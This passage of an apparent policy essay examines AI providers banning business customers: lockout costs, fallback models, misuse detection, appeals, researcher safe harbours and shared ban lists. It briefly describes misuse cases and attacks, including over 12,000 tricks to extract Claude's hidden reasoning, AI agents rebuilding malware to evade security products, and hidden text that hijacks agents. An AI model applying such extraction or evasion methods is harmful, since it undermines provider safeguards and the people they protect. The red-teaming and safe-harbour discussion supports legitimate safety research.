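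The Act doesn't help much after a sudden ban, because it sets out how a customer can leave but doesn't limit a provider's power to suspend one. A suspended firm still has a contract, so it could give notice to switch and demand its data. That argument is weaker if the provider has already terminated the contract, because there may be no transition period left. Even a successful request could take three months, and the firm needs its prompts immediately.

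### Open-weight models as a fallback

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so the developer can't take the model back from firms that already have a copy. By mid-2026, the gap in capability between the best open-weight and closed models was small. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely used index of AI ability, according to Taboga. It scored 57. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had been about five points below the best closed one.

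Many small firms don't need the best model during a lockout. Verint's main replacement, Qwen3-32B, is a fairly small open-weight model that answered customers' questions at least as well as the older Claude model, at a lower price.

Running a leading model on the firm's own machines takes large servers and specialist staff. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. That is more than a server with eight 141-gigabyte AI chips can hold. Renting two such servers around the clock would cost about $35,000 a month, at an assumed $3 an hour per chip. Taboga also points out that a firm running its own model needs machine-learning staff, tests and monitoring. A ten-person office has none of these. It could run a much smaller model on a good desktop computer, which would be enough for routine letters but probably not for long coding tasks.

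Most small firms would therefore pay a hosting company. At its July launch, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million generated, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. That is 70% less per token, but K3 used more tokens, so the saving on a full set of tests was 57%. It also ran at less than half Fable 5's speed. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was far cheaper and faster, though less capable.

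A host can also suspend a customer, but other companies may offer the same model, and a firm can move to one of them without adapting its prompts. It should still test the new host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that most hosts of a given model performed equally well, but some did worse on particular tasks, and the results changed over time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that public data on hosts shows more about price and speed than about the quality of the answers.

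A firm cannot assume that another provider will have capacity for new customers. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers soon after releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A ban or government order that locked out many businesses at once could cause a similar rush. A firm that plans to rely on a second provider should therefore open an account beforehand.

### When a standby pays for itself

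A standby is a second AI service that a firm keeps ready in case it loses the first. Suppose a firm has ten people whose time is worth $60 an hour, and they lose 40% of their output without AI. Each eight-hour day without AI costs the firm $1,920, so a ten-day lockout costs $19,200 if it has no standby. If it has one and people take a day to switch, the lockout costs $1,920.

For $1,200 a year, the firm could keep two seats with another provider at $25 a month each and spend ten hours testing its prompts there, then add eight seats if it needed them. The standby saves $17,280 in a lockout, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of one is above $1,200 ÷ $17,280, or about 7%. In general:

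break-even chance = yearly cost of the standby ÷ (daily loss × days of disruption it prevents)

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What changes | Loss without a standby | Loss with a standby | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $19,200 | $1,920 | 7% |
| The lockout lasts 30 working days | $57,600 | $1,920 | 2% |
| The lockout lasts two days | $3,840 | $1,920 | 63% |
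| Staff lose 20% of their output instead of 40% | $9,600 | $960 | 14% |
| The second model restores only half of the lost output | $19,200 | $10,560 | 14% |
| The standby costs $3,600 a year | $19,200 | $1,920 | 21% |
| An unprepared firm finds a replacement in three days | $5,760 | $1,920 | 31% |

The last row matters most for offices that mainly use a chat assistant. They can subscribe to another one on the first day of a lockout, so they are unlikely to lose ten days of work unless they need something that only the old account contained.

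No provider publishes the chance that a legitimate business will be locked out. Assuming the same detector as in the earlier example of the two companies shut out of Claude, a ten-person firm would have about a 1% chance each year. That alone would not justify spending $1,200 on a standby, but government orders and disputes with the provider add to the risk, and a standby is also useful during outages. If all ten people could open it at once, it would cover its cost by saving five hours a year.

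The letting agency should start by copying its instructions and templates to its own drive, which is cheaper than a standby. Copying them might take two hours a year, or $60 at $30 an hour. The agency's nine staff would lose about $270 a day without their assistant, so copies that shortened a lockout by three days would save $810. They would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a lockout were above about 7%. A $1,200 standby that saved nine days would pay for itself only if that chance were above 49%.

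A firm whose product doesn't work without the model has much more at stake. For example, a software company might take in $50,000 a month in subscriptions and keep 80 cents of each dollar after running costs. In a ten-day lockout, it would refund about $16,700. If 15% of its customers left, and each would otherwise have stayed another year, it would lose a further $72,000. With a tested fallback, it might be offline for a day, refund $1,700 and lose 1% of its customers, which would cost another $4,800. The fallback would save about $82,000.

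But this company's fallback costs more, because someone has to keep a second set of prompts working every time the product changes. At 200 hours a year and $60 an hour, that work costs $12,000 a year, and the break-even chance is about 15%, twice that of the ten-person office. On these figures alone, an owner might decide to take the risk.

That would be a mistake if a long lockout could close the company. If the business is worth $400,000 to its owner and would not survive ten days offline, the break-even chance falls to about 3%. The owner may want to pay even if the chance is lower, because closure would be permanent, while a company can absorb $12,000 a year.

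The fallback has to be independent of the first provider, since a second product built on the same company's model could stop on the same day. The software company should also send a small share of its real traffic through the second model every week, so that it finds problems such as a broken format or an expired key while the first model still works.

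## Access control as a tool of AI governance

A small firm that loses access to one AI provider can switch to another, but so can a fraudster who has been banned. People who want to keep dangerous users away from AI therefore have a reason to prefer a market with few providers. The market for frontier models already looks concentrated. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025.

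Each of these companies can watch a large share of the world's AI use and remove people who misuse it. A government that wants to restrict a model has to deal with only a few companies, as the US order of June 2026 showed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar control over the computing power needed to train frontier models. Companies that rent it out would check customers' identities and plans, which would make access "traceable, auditable, and revocable".

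### Misuse that only a provider can see

Anthropic says it has stopped some dangerous people by banning them. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance, biological misuse and weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. A freelance team in Russia was developing a swarm of attack drones that could select people as targets and detonate without human approval. Another operator ran dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude posing as a person. Those profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

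Some of these operations were almost undetectable in any single conversation. The dating apps' instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play. A Russian buyer evading trade controls asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked routine. A provider that only blocked harmful answers might have missed both, so there is a good case for judging an account as a whole, though this risks flagging honest importers, who ask for the same documents.

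In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the user's intent and skill, the help Claude could give and the likely damage. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The most common activity, which 69% of the users engaged in, was developing attack tools, mainly malware.

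These cases are good evidence that serious misuse happens and that a provider can find it, but much weaker evidence of Anthropic's accuracy. The company banned more than two million accounts in 2025, and it chose the 832 because it had enough detail about them. Outsiders can't check most of the cases, although Microsoft had already described one of the methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026.

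### Where banned users go next

Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool of accounts. A Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. A Chinese researcher working on software to suppress air defences used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, where no provider can switch it off. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes people who use different AI models at different stages of an operation.

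Banning a user prevents only the harm they can't do with the next best model. This may be a lot of harm if they need a frontier model to plan an attack, but it is little if they write scam messages. As open-weight models catch up with closed ones, bans may achieve less.

A mistaken ban usually hurts an honest firm with one account more than a correct ban hurts a well-prepared attacker with many. Alibaba, for example, had thousands. An innocent firm can also look guilty because criminals have used its account. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI API keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Either disabling that key or banning the company would have stopped them, but a ban would also have punished the victim.

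When many businesses depend on a few AI providers, a single mistake or government order affects more of them. OpenAI's error of 5 June 2026 hit many unrelated customers at once, and the government order a week later took two models from everybody. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the same danger with cloud companies, where an attack or one employee's mistake could stop dozens of AI applications. Restrictions can also weaken cyber defences. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, complained after the June order that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

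Providers write the rules, look for violations, decide who has broken them and usually hear the appeals, a combination of roles that a court would not allow. Providers have little reason to notice their mistakes, because an honest customer who gives up looks the same in their data as a fraudster who moves on.

### How much would an explanation help an attacker?

Some attackers would certainly make good use of detailed reasons for a ban. One AI company trying to copy Claude sent it more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger attack. A Russian espionage group automated a similar process, using AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. If a provider told such a group exactly what had triggered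 a ban, the group would have less testing to do.

But both groups learned what they needed without any explanation. Someone with thousands of accounts can vary their behaviour and see which ones survive. An honest firm can't experiment this way, so secrecy costs it more. How much each side gains depends on the level of detail:

| What the provider discloses | What an honest firm can do | What an attacker learns |
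|---|---|---|
| Only that it closed the account | Guess | That this account no longer works |
| The rule, such as the one against malware | Send relevant evidence, such as a contract for security testing | Very little |
| The date and type of activity | Find the conversation and the employee, or discover a stolen login | Which of several activities the provider noticed |
| The exact signal behind the ban | Show precisely why the signal was misleading | How to avoid that signal next time |

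The first two steps down the table mainly help honest firms. A firm that knows the rule, date and activity can usually explain itself, so the last step mainly helps attackers.

How much detail a provider should give about a ban also depends on the offence. The detector in the earlier example banned 250 abusive established businesses and 500 legitimate ones. As a rough calculation, suppose that giving specific reasons got 200 of the legitimate businesses back to work a week sooner, and that each would otherwise have lost $20,000 that week, like the translation company. That would save them $4 million. If giving reasons also helped 25 abusive businesses return undetected, it would still be worthwhile as long as each of those did less than $160,000 of harm. Someone who resells cheap subscriptions rarely does that much, but an extortion gang easily can. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attackers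 took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

Anthropic already chooses which details to disclose when it publishes its investigations. It described the Yemeni group's projects and evasion methods in detail, explained how the dating apps could hide a payment browser during app-store reviews, and listed web addresses that their operator used. It withheld other details, such as the identities under which the operator published the apps, and sent them directly to Apple and Google. The email to Belo, by contrast, did not name a rule. The public accounts may have been safer to release because the investigations were over, but Anthropic could have told Belo the rule without revealing how it detects violations.

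### Fairer procedures and how attackers might abuse them

Naming the rule, the date and the type of activity would have helped both Belo and the agricultural company, whose employee could only wonder whether fertiliser or GPS satellites had something to do with the decision. Explanations take staff time, but *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests using AI to explain a complicated policy violation in plain language, collect the user's reply and summarise it for a human reviewer. This could save enough staff time to offer better appeals even to customers with only nine seats. However, a language model can write a convincing explanation of the wrong cause, so the reviewer should see the original evidence as well as the summary.

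Human review would help businesses most if the reviewer could ask them questions. Anthropic told Belo that its staff had confirmed the violation, so having a person read the evidence wasn't enough. If Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can already ask for proof of identity, and it bans the account only if the user fails to provide it. A provider could similarly ask a company for its registration and a short description of its work. But registration alone proves little, because a reseller can operate through a shell company, as Anthropic says the Chinese AI company MiniMax did to resell access to American models. Several years of payments and a working website would be harder to fake.

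A deadline for reviews is useful only if missing it has consequences for the provider. If a case from an established business is late, the provider could send it to a senior reviewer after, say, three working days, and refund the subscription for every day after that. This would be safer than restoring access automatically, which would invite attackers to flood the queue with appeals. The refund would be small, but it would give the provider a record of how often it was late.

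Read-only access during a review would let a firm copy its work, check its bills and find the conversation that prompted the review. It would use almost no computing power. But some files are dangerous in themselves. Chinese operatives used Claude to compile dossiers on religious leaders, and a provider shouldn't return those. Someone with a stolen login could also use read-only access to copy a firm's secrets. The provider should therefore limit this access to an administrator whose identity it has checked, and leave out the material under investigation.

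An outside reviewer could examine the provider's secret evidence in confidence, question both sides, and tell the customer only which rule was at issue and whether the ban should stand. This is the best way to give customers reasons while protecting security, because someone independent could test the exact signal behind the ban without publishing it. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If we guess that 1% came from established businesses and that each outside review cost $500, the total would have been about $2 million. However, a reviewer chosen and paid by the provider might learn not to disagree with it too often, and no reviewer could have overturned the government's order in June. EU law already gives some users an outside settlement body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

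*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from AI: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. All the procedures described here could stop or correct a mistaken lockout, and asking a question early could prevent one, but none would compensate the translation company for its $20,000 loss.

### When customers can't leave an unsafe vendor

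In principle, business customers can also discipline AI providers by reporting faults, demanding repairs or taking their money elsewhere. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how high switching costs can weaken this pressure and leave everyone less safe.

Their model has three parties: a vendor that makes an AI system, a "deployer" (a business that uses it) and a regulator. The vendor decides how open to make its system to checks and how much to do to prevent harm. The deployer then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. In the basic version, the regulator can penalise the vendor for harm only if it has evidence, some of which comes from the deployer's monitoring.

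Monitoring costs money, and the deployer does it because evidence helps it get compensation or a repair. When leaving is expensive, the vendor can more easily ignore its complaints, so the same evidence is worth less:

effective recourse = full recourse ÷ (1 + switching cost)

A deployer has half of its full recourse when the switching cost is 1, and a tenth when it is 9. With less recourse, the deployer monitors less and produces less evidence, which lowers the vendor's risk of penalties. The vendor then does less to prevent harm but still provides the minimum documentation that buyers require. The product becomes less safe while the paperwork looks the same, which Burnat and Davidson call "proxy compliance."

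Their worked example reduces to two equations:

m = (0.6 − e) ÷ (1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + m) + D

- m is the deployer's monitoring and e is the vendor's effort to prevent harm, which can't exceed 0.6.
- s is the switching cost and D is the strength of independent audits.
- 0.6 is the chance of harm if the vendor does nothing, and 0.2 is the minimum openness that buyers demand.
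- exp is the exponential function.

Solving the equations together gives the results below. The third row applies them to a case that Burnat and Davidson don't report.

| Situation | s | D | Monitoring | Prevention | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive to switch, no independent audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Cheaper to switch | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Free to switch | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 21% |
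| Cheaper to switch, strong independent audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Easier switching removes much of the harm but never all of it, because even a deployer that can leave freely monitors only as much as it finds worthwhile. In this example, audits of strength 0.42 or more eliminate the harm at any switching cost, so the result in the last row is due to the audits alone, not to their combination with easier switching.

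The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to real companies. The model has a single vendor and a single round of decisions, so it omits competition and reputation, which might discipline a vendor even if its customers monitor nothing. It also omits deliberate misuse by customers, the main reason for bans. Burnat and Davidson find that easier switching helps most where the deployer has much to lose and can monitor well, so the mechanism probably matters more for a hospital or a bank than for the letting agency, which would be unlikely to audit its chatbot even if switching were free.

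The model also leaves out bans, which could strengthen its effect. A firm that fears losing its account may hesitate to report a fault publicly, or even to test for one. That fear would reduce the firm's recourse much as a higher switching cost does.

### Researchers who risk a ban by testing for safety

Independent audits work only if the auditors can keep using the product. Testing an AI model for dangers often means asking for things its rules forbid, such as instructions for a crime, to see whether it refuses. These requests look like misuse to an automated check.

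*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reports that accounts were suspended during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withholds most details to protect the researchers. It describes one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without a warning or a reason. Suspended users can quickly lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blocks on their payment cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. The paper found an appeals process at only three of seven AI companies. Those findings are now old, and Anthropic, which was not one of the three, has since introduced appeals.

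The paper describes researchers who avoid the risk by choosing safer topics or delaying their work until they see what happens to others. Its evidence comes from informal conversations with people who did do such research, a limitation noted in the text, so it can't show how many others gave up.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on privacy and on reporting flaws. A "legal safe harbour" would stop a company from suing these researchers, and a "technical safe harbour" would stop it from closing their accounts. Neither would excuse real misuse, because researchers would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, and the company would not be the only judge of whether they had.

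The technical promise could work in two ways:

1. A university or another trusted body approves researchers beforehand and gives them API keys that the company can trace to it. The body answers for any misuse of those keys.
2. The company suspends accounts as usual, but offers researchers an appeal with published criteria, a deadline and a reasoned decision, ideally with independent reviewers.

Both would suit small businesses too. A trade association could vouch for established members in the same way, though few associations would want to be responsible for what thousands of firms type into a chatbot.

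Providers have adopted the legal promise more readily than the technical one. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside testers. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which helps companies collect reports of security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if a third party does (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*), but these promises do not help a researcher who loses an account.

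OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control. OpenAI chooses its outside testers through an application process, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw and to coordinate with the company before publishing it. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying the public for reports of certain safety problems, including hidden text that hijacks an AI agent at least half the time and ways to evade OpenAI's suspensions. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers only in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risks. Researchers therefore still need an invitation for much of the testing that Longpre and colleagues wanted to open up.

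Small firms face the same problem when they test their own products. Before the letting agency launched its chatbot, its freelancer would be wise to try to trick it into revealing a tenant's address. The doctoral student who lost an OpenAI account over suspected "Cyber Abuse" was researching similar weaknesses. Anthropic now has a Cyber Verification Program that lets people who defend computer systems keep doing work the company's checks might otherwise block. The program should help a security consultancy, but a freelancer who builds chatbots for letting agencies may not think to apply.

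### Should providers have a duty to serve?

Railways and telephone companies have long had to serve customers on equal terms, and some scholars want similar rules for AI. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI should not be left to a few companies that control several layers of the industry, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. Such a company can favour its own products, copy its customers' ideas or make it hard for them to leave. They accept that combining layers can also improve a product, as cable companies once argued when rivals wanted to offer internet service over their lines. Because a company can use a technical argument to hide a commercial motive, they want an expert regulator with the power to demand technical information. Such a regulator would have been useful in Windsurf's case, where outsiders couldn't tell how short of computing power Anthropic was.

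Ramzanali and Rajan propose a rule that would bar providers selling API access from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in price, speed or quality, and would count a provider's own applications as customers. The rule would also cover access itself, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*. Their main example is Windsurf, but they also mention that Anthropic limited how staff at its competitor xAI could use Claude through Cursor, which meant blocking a customer's customer. Providers could still turn away terrorists and criminals and slow down spammers.

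This rule would probably have helped Windsurf, since Anthropic kept supplying its competitor Cursor. It would have done little for Belo, because Anthropic suspected a violation, which would be a legitimate reason to refuse service. The rule would not by itself require a good explanation or a prompt appeal, since a provider that ignored every small customer's appeal would still be treating them equally.

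The safety objection to a duty to serve is that a provider often has to act on suspicion. If it had to prove misuse before refusing anyone, it might have kept serving the Russian buyer whose requests all looked mundane. It might also have to serve customers whose work is legal but harmful. Anthropic banned an account that was building software to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for a commercial surveillance company. It found no evidence that anyone had yet used the later stages of the system against real targets, and many countries allow companies to sell such tools. A duty with exceptions only for crime could force a provider to help build them. But an exception for anything the provider calls unsafe would be too wide, because the provider could use it to exclude a competitor.

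Equal treatment and safety rules can coexist if the rules are public and apply to everyone, including the provider's own products. A provider could, for example, reserve its riskiest features for verified security professionals, as long as its competitors' customers could qualify on the same terms. In July 2026, *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* asked the US Senate for mandatory safety tests of new models and pointed to the long history of equal-treatment rules for telecommunications companies as a lesson for AI.

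Providers also object that a company should be free to choose its customers. *Trinko* gave that freedom strong protection in American antitrust law, but the decision doesn't stop Congress from limiting it. Abrams (2025), in *Clarifying Trinko as Precedent in EHR and AI Memory Duty to Deal*, reads part of the decision as a guide to which disputes belong with regulators instead of courts. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, doubts that the old law on carriers is coherent enough to guide internet regulation. A railway must carry most lawful goods, but it doesn't have to check them for signs of a planned attack, as an AI provider may need to do with customers' requests.

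The case for a duty to serve also depends on how long the providers' power lasts. OpenAI had half of the market for model APIs at the end of 2023 and 27% two years later, while Anthropic rose to 40%. A company that can lose its lead that fast is not much like a railway. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of short monopolies can still do lasting damage, because a start-up that loses access to the best model for six months may not survive. That argument is strongest for firms whose product is the model's output, and weaker for firms like the letting agency, which could use the second-best model with little effect on its business.

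A shortage of computing power makes any duty to serve harder to carry out. A provider that can't supply everyone needs a fair way to ration, and equal treatment might mean slower service for all. For most small firms, a duty to give reasons and review mistakes would be more useful than a duty to serve, and it would leave the provider free to refuse dangerous customers.

### Shared warnings and shared ban lists

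Providers already warn one another about misuse. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its service after earlier misuse, and Anthropic found an operation producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. It closed the account and the organisation behind it. The same person had used the same method to advertise Kenyan shops, so the ban ended that business too. Anthropic found no sign that the political posts had reached real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, after which OpenAI warned other companies.

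This cooperation makes it harder for an attacker to use one provider after another. There seems to be no shared list, at least no public one, that automatically extends one AI provider's ban to the others. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes checking the customers of large computing centres against global watchlists.

If AI providers shared a list of customers they had cut off, it might affect small firms much as MATCH affects merchants. MATCH is a Mastercard database in which banks record merchants whose card-processing accounts they have closed. An entry normally stays for five years, and a merchant who disputes it usually has to persuade the bank that made it. Other banks can still accept the merchant, but many won't.

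If AI providers automatically applied one another's bans through a shared list, each mistake would do more harm. Suppose three providers each wrongly ban one legitimate firm in a thousand every year, and their mistakes are unrelated. About three firms in a thousand would lose one provider, but only one in a billion would lose all three. With a shared list, about three in a thousand would lose all three, and any backup provider a firm had paid for would stop working on the same day. The difference would be smaller in practice, because a security consultant wrongly flagged by one provider's detector may well be flagged by the others.

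Competition law also limits agreements between providers, because US law is much stricter with competitors who jointly refuse a customer than with one company that refuses alone. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their private telephone lines to a small securities dealer in Dallas and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour, partly because he had received no notice, explanation or hearing. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that a lack of fair procedure does not by itself make an expulsion illegal, and that it matters whether the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Three companies with 88% of the market might well meet that test.

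A joint list could still be lawful if it targeted fraud and had fair procedures, but the legal uncertainty gives a careful provider reason to act alone. It also gives providers an excuse to share less than they safely could. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged technical signs of a cyberattack. Congress set it to expire in 2025 and later extended it. The act was not written for romance scams or fake political campaigns, and it doesn't cover an agreement to refuse a customer.

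Anthropic's handling of the Kenyan case suggests a safer arrangement. It treated OpenAI's tip as a reason to investigate and made its own decision. Providers could exchange stolen card numbers, web addresses and descriptions of methods, which identify an attack more reliably than a customer's name does. A provider that did share a name could also promise to tell the others if it reversed the ban. Otherwise a firm like Belo, which one provider cleared within a day, might remain a suspect at the rest.
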